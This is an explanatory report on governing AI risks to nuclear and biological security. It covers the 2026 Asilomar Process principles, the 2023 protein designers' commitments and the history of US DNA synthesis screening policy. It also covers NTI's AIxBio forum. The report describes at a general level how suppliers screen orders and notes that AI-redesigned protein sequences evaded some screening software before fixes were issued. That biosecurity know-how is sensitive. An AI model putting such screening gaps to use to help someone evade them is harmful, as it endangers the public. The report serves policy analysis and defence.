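- Has it changed them as much for non-state groups, which might sabotage a plant, build a crude device or trick a nuclear-armed state into firing?
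- What has it changed for biological weapons, for states and for others?
- How could AI help arms control, for example by checking compliance or simulating how a crisis escalates?

The organisers asked for real examples as well as opinions. This was sensible because so much of the evidence on uplift comes from demonstrations and test scores.

The second session, on remedies, continued after lunch. The speakers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Swiss foreign ministry and several universities and research centres. CNS asked them which national and international rules might work, what stood in the way, and how far the industry could regulate itself. It also asked how to improve red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Its last question was whether anyone could imagine "AI with a conscience".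 Lee then joined a roundtable with Will Marshall, who runs the satellite company Planet Labs, and the CNS researcher Jeffrey Lewis.

Late in the afternoon the participants split into three groups for 75 minutes. One discussed AI tools for forecasting nuclear proliferation, another discussed biological threats, and the third discussed options for governance. CNS suggested that they also discuss guiding principles "if time permits".

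The groups reported back the next morning. Herzog, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen then discussed how AI could make a crisis escalate. A second round of small groups covered views from other regions, the concerns of students and early-career staff, and demonstrations of AI tools.

The two-hour final session was for proposals. Yanliang Pan of CNS covered gaps in knowledge, Allison Berke discussed proposals on biology, and Stephen Herzog discussed proposals on nuclear weapons. Zoe Gastelum of Sandia National Laboratories and Douglas Shaw, a consultant, spoke about guiding principles of the past and future. This left little time to negotiate a text. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had three and a half days, and their working groups arrived with draft rules.

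### Who adopted the principles

William Potter, the director of CNS, chaired the final session. The five people named on the principles are Potter and all of the session's speakers except Gastelum. Five days after the conference, CNS announced that its secretariat would "soon produce a statement of principles and an agenda for action". Berke and colleagues published the principles on 18 June, with the words "Adopted by the Secretariat" under the title. They write that they adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. Shaw and colleagues mention "further deliberation" after the conference but do not say who took part.

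Some readers have taken the principles for a consensus. The JOAI's *Experts agree on seven principles to address AI-related risks*, an AI-written news digest, reported that the principles "were agreed upon". Herzog and colleagues had written only that the principles "arose from" the conference, though a hurried reader could easily take that to mean agreement.

The organisers wrote the principles themselves, so the principles alone are not evidence that the participants support them. OpenAI did not accept new legal obligations by sending a speaker, and neither did the Swiss government. Most participants may well agree with the text, but the organisers have not published a count, and Shaw and colleagues report no disagreements in their account of the meeting. Writing the text themselves let the organisers include demands that a vote might have removed. They describe it as the first statement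 of a continuing Asilomar Process and say it remains open to refinement.

### What the principles cover

The seven principles apply to very different people, from software developers to heads of state. Existing rules already cover parts of most of them.

| Principle, shortened | Mainly for | Closest existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect human survival | Anyone using AI in these fields | The NPT and the BWC |
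| 2. Keep nuclear decisions under human control | Nuclear-armed states | Political pledges, including the American-Chinese one of 2024 |
| 3. Strengthen non-proliferation and stability | Governments and research institutions | The NPT, export controls and crisis hotlines |
| 4. Anticipate risks from new models | Frontier AI developers | European and Californian laws, and companies' own safety policies |
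| 5. Use AI responsibly in monitoring | Inspectors and analysts | Confidentiality rules for nuclear inspections |
| 6. Include all countries | Governments and international bodies | Promises of peaceful cooperation in the NPT and the BWC |
| 7. Prevent disinformation and attacks on facilities | Developers, governments and plant operators | Criminal law and a convention on protecting nuclear material |

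*The Asilomar principles of June 2026 and the existing rules that come closest to them.*

The first principle requires AI systems to reinforce the barriers against nuclear and biological weapons and "never erode" them. Read literally, this would rule out almost any model that is good at biology, because such models are dual-use. Berke and colleagues presumably mean a model's overall effect, but they do not say so or explain how to measure it. Uplift trials could show whether a model helps novices, but would show little about whether it helps a state programme. The treaties are of limited help because they bind governments and affect companies only through national laws, most of which predate today's AI models.

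The text is less specific about biology than about nuclear weapons. One principle is devoted to nuclear command, but none covers nucleic acid synthesis screening or access to biological AI tools, both of which the 2025 entreaty on AI discussed in some detail.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Under the second principle, AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons. The first two verbs are close to what Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, but the third goes further. If software mistakes a harmless signal for a missile and a president orders a launch in response, the software has arguably caused the launch even though a person made the decision.

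The 2024 pledge has not led to detailed rules. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step with much work left to do. The guests on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, both former American officials, also treat it as only a starting point. No formal talks followed, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of a New York Times report. Trump, Xi and Putin did not mention AI in nuclear weapons at their recent summit in Shenzhen. Scharre and Depp add that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. That may leave time to write rules before the software is in place.

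Formal human control can also mean little in practice. Christopher Ford, a former American official, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (New Paradigms Forum) that people overwhelmed with information may rely so heavily on a machine that they effectively give up their own judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI systems can worsen people's blind spots and make a crisis escalate faster. Berke and colleagues anticipate this problem and require that people be able to override the system even under severe time pressure and when automation bias may distort their judgement. But a person's ability to resist a machine's advice depends on training and time as well as the system's design.

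The most demanding requirement in the second principle is that governments should introduce new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when someone has shown that they "decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". As written, this applies to all such systems, with or without AI. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* reports that 41 of the 46 American weapons and related systems examined will receive new or upgraded digital components. Not all of these are command systems, but the number suggests how much evidence governments would need to gather. Because they can't measure the risk from a series of past nuclear wars, they would have to argue from exercises and false alarms. The requirement also doesn't account for the risks of keeping an ageing system.

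Herbert Lin of Stanford, who spoke at the conference, had earlier proposed a list of criteria that is easier to apply. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists the features of a lower-risk use: little is at stake, people have time to review the output, there are clear criteria for judging it, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. A planner could use this list to sort proposals, for example by approving maintenance-scheduling software well before software that interprets warnings.

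### An audit "in both data and logic"

Berke and colleagues also require any AI system that supports nuclear decisions to be "auditable in both data and logic". Civilian and military authorities should be able to audit it in peacetime and in crises. A simple example, with invented figures, shows why an auditor would need to examine both the data and the logic.

Suppose a warning centre uses an AI system that combines satellite and radar readings and estimates the probability that an attack has begun. In tests it raised the alarm in 99% of simulated attacks and gave a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. To turn an alarm into a probability, the system also needs an assumption about how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. If its designers put that at 1 in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is real is

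0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%.

If they expected the centre to rely on the system mainly in crises, they might have put it at 1 in 100. The same alarm would then give

0.99 × 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 91%.

An officer could therefore see either 1% or 91% on the screen with the same sensor readings, depending on an assumption in the logic. An auditor who checked only the data would miss this, because the satellites work and the records are untouched. Checking only the logic isn't enough either, because the auditor could miss a faulty radar and might not notice that the 99% figure comes entirely from simulations, since nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

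In this example the auditor can find the assumption and question it. In a neural network, which learns from examples, no single line of code contains the assumption, because its effect is spread across a very large number of learned values. Auditors can change the inputs and watch how the output changes, but they learn only about the cases they try, and the cases that matter here are rare. A strict reading of "auditable in logic" might therefore rule out large neural networks in nuclear warning altogether. Under a looser reading, thorough testing would be enough. Berke and colleagues do not say which they intend, and a government could meet one standard but not the other.

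In peacetime the auditors could spend weeks replaying past false alarms to see what the system would have advised, but a crisis would leave no time for this, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. The designers would have to do the work beforehand. For instance, they could make the screen show which sensors agree and what starting assumption the system is using. A leader could then ask whether the radar confirms the satellite data. The system should also keep a complete record so that investigators can find out later what went wrong.

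The US Department of Defense already has a similar rule for AI in general. Its 2020 ethical principles call for auditable methods and data sources, but they are department policy and do not require audits by civilians outside the department or audits during a crisis. A legislature could require both and appoint auditors with security clearances.

A foreign government would find the audit much harder to check. Lin thinks international limits on AI in nuclear weapons are unlikely because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". A government that let a rival examine its warning software would also show the rival how to deceive it. A survey by Lora Saalman, summarised in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), found that China and India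 have released little about their nuclear command systems, while the United States has published a great deal. The audit would therefore give rivals little reassurance, and is best understood as something each state can do for its own safety.

### Companies, inspectors and governments

The third principle is mainly for governments. Berke and colleagues call for "behavioral arms control", or limits on what states do rather than what they own. One example is Melanie Sisson's proposal, reported by The Straits Times, that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command. Other governments can see whether a hotline exists or whether a state has made such a promise. They would find it harder to tell whether the state has kept that promise, because the victim of an attack may not know if a person ordered it or a program malfunctioned. Berke and colleagues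 also want nuclear and biological research to become safer and more resistant to proliferation, but they set no standard for judging this.

The fourth principle will probably be the most familiar to AI companies. Berke and colleagues want developers to assess new capabilities before releasing a model and to support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Several companies already publish such assessments. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit frontier models for safety inspections.

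Outsiders can check part of this by comparing the date of a published assessment with the date of release. They cannot judge the assessment's quality so easily, because the company chooses what to test. The principle also goes beyond current practice in that developers should consider how a new capability might change someone's incentives to acquire weapons, as well as whether it would help them succeed. A safety team can measure whether a model answers virology questions, but it has no comparable test for whether a foreign government will feel threatened by the model. Judging that would require the expertise that weapons specialists and diplomats are supposed to bring to the meetings.

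Berke and colleagues add that companies' "legal, financial, and institutional obligations" should put preventing extinction first. No general rule of company law requires this, and they do not say whether it would take new legislation, changes to company charters or something else.

The fifth principle applies to people who use AI to look for secret weapons work. Shaw and colleagues suggest AI could help analysts spot changes in satellite images of sensitive sites, or combine many weak signs, such as purchases of equipment and orders for biological materials. Inspectors could also study a digital model of a plant before visiting it. Berke and colleagues insist that existing standards for evidence should still apply and that people should remain accountable for the conclusions.

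An inspectorate could show it meets this principle by testing its software on known cases and publishing the error rates. But a government accused of cheating will want to know how the software reached its conclusion, while the inspectors will want to hide details that would help others cheat. Berke and colleagues recognise the inspectors' concern and say that monitoring models themselves need protection. The difficulty in biology is more basic, because the BWC has no inspectorate to apply such standards.

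The sixth principle, inclusion, is partly a matter of fairness. Berke and colleagues want all countries to benefit from AI, and they want restrictions on dangerous capabilities to go together with efforts to reduce the reasons for seeking weapons. Inclusion also has a practical purpose, as RAND (2026) found that several of the safeguards it recommends against AI-enabled biological attacks lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. But restrictions can work against inclusion. When Anthropic limits its most advanced biological capabilities to verified users, scientists in countries it regards as adversaries are likely to lose access, even if their work is peaceful. Berke and colleagues do not explain how to choose between safety and access in such cases. They also do not define a fair share of the benefits, so compliance would be hard to check.

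The seventh principle combines two different problems, attacks on facilities and disinformation. Rules against attacks on facilities are easier to write. Sabotage and theft are already crimes, and the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material obliges its members to protect civilian nuclear plants. Regulators can also run drills and test a plant's defences against AI-assisted intrusion. Disinformation is much harder to regulate, because a convincing false report of a nuclear launch or an outbreak could come from a model that anyone can download. Developers can make their own products refuse to write such reports, and governments can prepare to correct them quickly, but neither can prevent every false report.

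### The case for acting early

Anticipatory arms control appeals to the organisers partly because they doubt that treaties can deal with AI. Traditional agreements limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. Shaw and colleagues argue that AI will have its most important effects by changing other systems, and that what it does depends heavily on who uses it and what information they give it. They cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work helps explain why restraint is harder when governments cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. AI is an extreme case, since the same model may write software for a bank and for an army.

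They also think the treaty system is unusually weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Non-proliferation talks had barely covered AI. In December 2025, CNS helped to organise a meeting of American and Chinese experts in Vienna. Participants noted that no NPT meeting had discussed AI and nuclear issues in substance, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). Five months later, negotiators at the NPT review conference dropped the subject from their draft.

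Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers, governments and weapons experts should agree on standards before a capability spreads. Researchers outside the Asilomar group partly agree in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). They doubt that governments can rebuild the old treaty system among three major nuclear powers, but think agreements on AI in nuclear weapons might have better prospects than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. They are starting a project to look for measures that Washington and Beijing could accept. Their view supports the organisers' choice of subject, but it is still a hope about future negotiations.

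The conference itself has attracted little published criticism, but several writers reject the broader idea of governing AI like a nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* compares AI's contribution to a weapons programme with that of additional physics PhDs, whom nobody regulates as weapons. It adds that the danger may still be hypothetical. The comparison is partly right, because AI is only one of many things a programme needs. But physicists take years to train and can report what they see or refuse to help, whereas a company can make the same model available to millions of people in a day.

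Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language version of an essay from the American journal of that name, makes a stronger objection. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while AI is built by private companies with strong commercial motives. Inspectors can also track nuclear material far better than they can track AI components. The essay also notes that AI has not yet caused a disaster that would create lasting political pressure for oversight, as the use of nuclear weapons did in 1945.

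Shaw and colleagues also say that AI does not suit traditional treaties. They propose relying instead on shared norms and voluntary restraint by companies, which avoids having to count AI systems but makes cheating harder to detect. A norm can still be useful when nobody can verify compliance, if those involved benefit from following it, as a state does when it avoids being misled by its own warning system. It is much less reliable when breaking it brings an advantage, such as a faster product launch or a better way to find an enemy's missiles.

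### Does a standing forum already exist?

The organisers say that no permanent forum yet brings developers, governments and weapons experts together early enough. Others already do parts of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has continuing programmes on AI and biology and on AI and nuclear issues, and it published *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* in January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, brought the first group from its training programme on AI and nuclear policy to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes the visit and argues that the AI and nuclear professions urgently need to understand each other better. UNIDIR holds its own conference on AI and security, which brings together diplomats, industry and researchers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics*.

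The lack of such a forum is therefore less complete than the organisers suggest. Their proposal is still different, because the Frontier Model Forum represents companies and UNIDIR's conference covers international security much more broadly. None of these bodies brings all three groups together to concentrate on nuclear and biological weapons. However, the Asilomar Process does not do this continuously either. It has held one two-day conference, and the next will take place a year later. Anthropic, by contrast, had to decide within weeks or months whether to release *Claude Mythos Preview*. A forum meant to help with such decisions would need members who could meet at short notice and see confidential test results. The organisers have not published a plan for that.

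### Support and follow-up

Shaw and colleagues write that "several leading AI companies" and "multiple states" have endorsed the need for a continuing process, but do not name them. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind provided speakers and several foreign ministries sent people. But wanting further meetings is a much smaller commitment than accepting the principles, and outsiders cannot hold an unnamed company to either. Elsewhere in the article, Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many of the firms and investors driving AI do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility, and that few qualified people are available for the companies that want to hire them.

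Most of the follow-up since July has been research. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies published a special issue of its journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*, on AI and weapons of mass destruction. In it, Herzog examines how AI is changing the politics of these weapons, and Pan examines how it is changing the use of public sources to monitor nuclear and missile programmes. Herzog has also proposed a six-month American-Chinese pilot project to test whether AI can help protect civilian nuclear materials and plants against theft, sabotage and terrorism. The proposal is more concrete than anything in the principles because it would give the two countries results to compare.

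By late November 2026, the centre's lists of its work included neither a second statement from the Asilomar Process nor a separate document setting out the "agenda for action" announced in April. The principles may be meant to serve as that agenda, but they don't set deadlines or assign tasks to anyone.

CNS plans a second Asilomar conference for April 2027, together with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The heads of both partner organisations spoke at the first conference. The organisers want to include younger participants, more countries and people who don't already agree with them, because they think a process run mainly by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. In 2026, all three speakers in the group on international perspectives worked at American institutions. UNIDIR's contacts with diplomats could help bring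 in speakers from elsewhere. Persuading reluctant companies will probably be harder. The organisers could start by asking companies that already support the process to say so publicly and to name one principle they will follow.

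## What did protein designers agree when they met about AI misuse, and did it change anything?

A group of protein designers met in Seattle on 25 October 2023, before the Asilomar Process began, which is too recent to have changed much. In March 2024 the group published a set of voluntary commitments, which 186 scientists had signed by April 2025. The signers promised, among other things, to buy DNA only from companies that check their orders and customers. In November 2026 the White House imposed much the same rule on federally funded researchers, with penalties for breaking it, but the government's rule had older and stronger causes than the Seattle meeting.

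### The Seattle summit

Protein designers use biological AI tools to invent new proteins for medicines and vaccines. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington is a leading centre for this work, and its director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the summit brought together researchers, companies, funders, specialists in cybersecurity and DNA synthesis, and officials, including some from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar conference was "our explicit model".

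The biologists at Asilomar voted on a text before they went home. The protein designers instead continued their discussion for four months after they met, and the organisers then collected signatures. Nobody had to accept wording they disliked, but the list of names does not show how many people declined to sign.

The organisers released the statement at a conference in Boston on 8 March 2024 with more than 100 signatures. A week later, 154 people from 28 countries had signed, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). The organisers invited researchers who develop AI for predicting or designing biological molecules to sign, and kept a separate list of supporters that anyone could join. No researchers from Google DeepMind, which had used its AlphaFold program to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, were among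 the early signatories, but two had signed by April 2025. People signed as individuals, so their employers took on no obligation.

### What the signatories promised

The statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), contains ten commitments. Some are very general, such as doing research that benefits society. Four are specific enough that an outsider could conceivably check them.

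| Commitment | How a scientist could keep it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Buy DNA only from firms that screen | Use a shared list of such firms | Purchase records, if the laboratory releases them |
| Evaluate protein design software | Look for serious risks before release and limit access if they remain | Whether the developer published an evaluation |
| Review risks at regular, secure meetings | Organise or attend meetings with regulators and other experts | Whether the meetings take place |
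| Report concerning research | Tell the authorities if someone intends harm or breaks the law | Very little, since such reports are usually confidential |

*Four of the ten commitments of March 2024, paraphrased.*

The commitment on software leaves the most room for judgement. Developers must deal with "meaningful" risks, but the statement does not define the word, and it has no scale like the one from 1975, which matched precautions to types of experiment. The signatories also wanted to protect the free exchange of software and methods, and wrote that nobody should use exaggerated risks as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". Developers can therefore cite the statement to support either publishing a model or withholding it.

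### Why they chose DNA synthesis

The signatories reasoned that a protein designed on a computer cannot cause harm until someone makes it. Researchers usually do this by ordering DNA that encodes the protein and putting it into cells, which then produce the protein. The signatories therefore considered DNA synthesis "a key biosecurity checkpoint". A check at this stage works whatever software the designer used, even if someone has copied and altered it.

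The choice also suited the signatories, because they could keep sharing their software while another industry did most of the checking. That does not make it a bad choice, but people agree more easily on a rule when most of the burden falls on someone else.

To screen an order for nucleic acid synthesis, the supplier first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

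Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from an influenza virus for vaccine research. The software flags the gene, but the supplier confirms that the laboratory exists and works on influenza, and fills the order. If a new customer places the same order and cannot name an institution or explain the purpose, the supplier should refuse. Checking both sequences and customers lets the supplier serve vaccine researchers without relying entirely on customers' honesty.

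### Have the signatories kept their word?

The statement does not require signatories to report what they have done, and the organisers told GeekWire they had no intention of enforcing it, so evidence of its effect is patchy.

The signatories' promise to hold meetings led to at least one, the Responsible Biodesign Workshop, which scientists, policymakers and people from industry held in Washington on 10 January 2025. It opened with a presentation of the commitments. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a reception the evening before, where scientists explained protein design to policy specialists. Rosetta Commons, which serves a community of protein software developers, worked on the event with partners including the vaccine funder CEPI and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation.

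Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommended screening that works on AI-generated designs, better assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and forums where scientists and policymakers could keep meeting. The workshop clearly grew out of the 2024 commitments. But if the participants still thought such forums needed building, the regular meetings promised in 2024 were probably not yet well established.

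The best example of a kept promise is another commitment, to help improve screening. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft both signed the statement, and they worked with screening specialists on a study published in October 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). In computer tests, the software that suppliers use missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* adds that the researchers did not show the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. The work changed how suppliers check orders, but it is less clear that the pledge prompted it, since Horvitz and Wittmann might have done it anyway.

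There is less evidence on whether developers evaluate their software. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, records what the makers of biological AI tools have done about biosecurity. For AlphaFold 3, it lists expert advice, community consultations and tests for dual-use risk, so such evaluation is evidently practical. But Google DeepMind has not signed the agreement as a company, and the repository relies heavily on developers' own statements.

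The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, found in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards. The signatories may still have kept their promise, because they agreed to restrict a tool only if they found a serious risk they could not remove. But it is hard to tell from an unrestricted tool whether its developer looked for risks and found none or never looked.

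### The case against a voluntary pledge

A pledge can make well-meaning scientists more careful and may help them notice a dangerous colleague. But anyone planning an attack can decline to sign, and the pledge does not stop people outside the group from buying DNA.

Competition also discourages screening. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls his industry's voluntary system "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means turning away a customer. A supplier that skips it may win the order, and one careless supplier can make the others' screening ineffective. Gammack would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on his competitors, but his account of the incentives is convincing.

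The protein designers' promise to buy only from suppliers that screen addresses this problem, because suppliers that skip the checks would lose business if enough customers did the same. It would not affect suppliers whose customers don't want to answer questions. The 186 signatories include many heads of laboratories, but they are a small part of a worldwide market, and nobody has shown that suppliers changed their behaviour to keep them.

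The criticism that voluntary promises can help an industry avoid regulation fits this group poorly. The statement itself suggests that scientists support policies requiring screening, and Baker and Horvitz later signed a public call for a law.

### How screening became American policy

Screening is much older than the Seattle summit. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals and showed how gene synthesis could be misused. Private groups were developing screening software by the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop common safeguards. In 2023 the US health department issued its own guidance for suppliers and customers.

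On 30 October 2023, five days after the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the White House promised strong new standards for screening. Five days was far too short for the summit to shape a major executive order, though some of Biden's science officials had been in Seattle for it. The institute mentions the order in its own account of the summit but doesn't claim credit for it.

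The promised framework followed on 29 April 2024, seven weeks after the protein designers published their commitments. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* traces the framework to the executive order and the 2023 guidance. The designers may have made the framework easier to defend, because prominent customers had just volunteered to do what it required. But they did not cause it, since the government had announced the new standards before they published anything.

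In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, but he kept the idea of screening. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that Trump and his predecessor both made federal funding conditional on it, and that Trump's AI Action Plan also included it. But the replacement was 15 months late, and the rules were confusing in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the old framework as scrapped. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in early October 2026 that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences by their function, whether or not they resemble a listed threat, and that the government had not issued the promised guidance. A voluntary pledge is more useful during such a gap, because scientists can keep choosing careful suppliers whatever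 the government does.

### The appeal of June 2026

The joint appeal by Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman was part of an open letter on DNA screening, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published late on 3 June. All three men signed the letter, which contains the same warning about virologists, word for word, that Semafor quoted. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* also lists them as signatories. Executives of AI companies were only a few of the signatories, who also included scientists, former officials and the heads of DNA companies.

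The full text is narrower than the general call for laws that Semafor reported. The signatories asked Congress to make DNA suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines screen orders, verify customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. They did not ask for new limits on AI models. Like the protein designers, the AI executives supported checks that another industry would carry out, though in this case leading companies in that industry wanted them too.

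The letter was also more cautious about AI than the headlines were. Its signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. This probably helped attract people who disagree about much else, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of a sceptical book about AI, and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies.

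Besides Baker and Horvitz, at least eight people on the 2024 list of supporters signed, including Emily Leproust, who runs the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, who co-wrote the workshop's recommendations, also signed. In *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, the Institute for Protein Design itself advocates screening and logging all synthetic DNA.

But the initiative came from elsewhere. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names two American policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, as the main organisers, and bills were already before Congress. Only two of the 186 scientists who had signed the commitments signed the letter. The others did not necessarily disagree with it, since the organisers seem to have wanted prominent names from several fields. Still, the overlap is better evidence that both efforts drew on the same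 circle of experts than that the letter was part of a campaign that began in Seattle.

On 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted the letter when he wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

The White House finally issued its new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what will change by October 2027. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

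Enforcement is the biggest difference from the protein designers' pledge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems, so the government will no longer rely on suppliers' own assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check their laboratories' purchases, which they never had under a pledge signed by individuals.

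The policy carries out Trump's order of May 2025, so neither the Seattle summit nor the June letter prompted it. The letter may have added some pressure, because officials were already months late when it appeared. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum for screening to bipartisan security concerns, industry support for binding requirements, and incidents that raised biosecurity fears. On this account, the protein designers were customers who supported an already popular idea.

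Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary checks to verified ones but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its terms vague and its coverage too narrow. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves out machines already in use, applies only in the United States and does nothing about dangerous work that doesn't need synthetic DNA.

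The policy also has a gap like the one in the 1970s, when the NIH could bind researchers it funded but not private companies. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen them all, but nothing requires it to. A later president can also rewrite the policy.

Congress could close the gap. The Senate bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and was still in committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The signatories of the June letter had asked Congress to act in the current session. By mid-November NTI, whose president had signed the letter, was urging lawmakers to merge the two bills and aim to pass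 the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

Even a law covering every American supplier would need frequent updating. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call the new policy a big step forward but warn that advances in AI and biology could make screening less robust than its supporters had hoped. Their warning is somewhat more credible because they work for Sentinel Bio, which has long championed screening. If they are right, scientists will have to rely more on the protein designers' other safeguard, evaluating software before releasing it.

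## What do policy workshops and crisis exercises on AI and biology contribute?

Developers who find a serious risk in a biological AI tool have to decide who may use it. The protein designers promised to limit access in such cases but did not say how. Small invitation-only meetings have worked out more of the details. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), RAND and the Federation of American Scientists have each held such meetings since 2024, with 14 to just over 50 participants. Their recommendations overlap heavily, and the most useful ones explain how a safeguard would work.

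### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI recommended an international forum on AI and biology in a 2023 report and gathered specialists on 11 January 2024 to plan it. The forum first met online on 10–11 April. According to NTI, more than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to be involved too. One remarked that the benefits of AI would take investment but the risks would come without it.

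NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* has a standing membership, unlike a single workshop, and technical working groups that prepare material for members to discuss. Its listed members include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and institutions in Jordan, Nigeria, India, Singapore and China.

In July 2025 the forum issued its international statement on biosecurity. NTI lists 43 signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and four people from Chinese institutions. They warned that AI could make biological attacks easier to carry out, more harmful and harder to defend against. They thought that within a few years a skilled attacker might be able to use AI to design something worse than natural pathogens, though they called the timing uncertain.

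The statement's signatories asked governments, companies and scientists to work together on safeguards but did not call for any particular one. Leaving out specifics probably made it easier for people in rival countries to sign, but it gave governments little to act on. The more concrete proposals in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, such as funding research on safeguards, are NTI's own. The list of signatories includes an Anthropic employee but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

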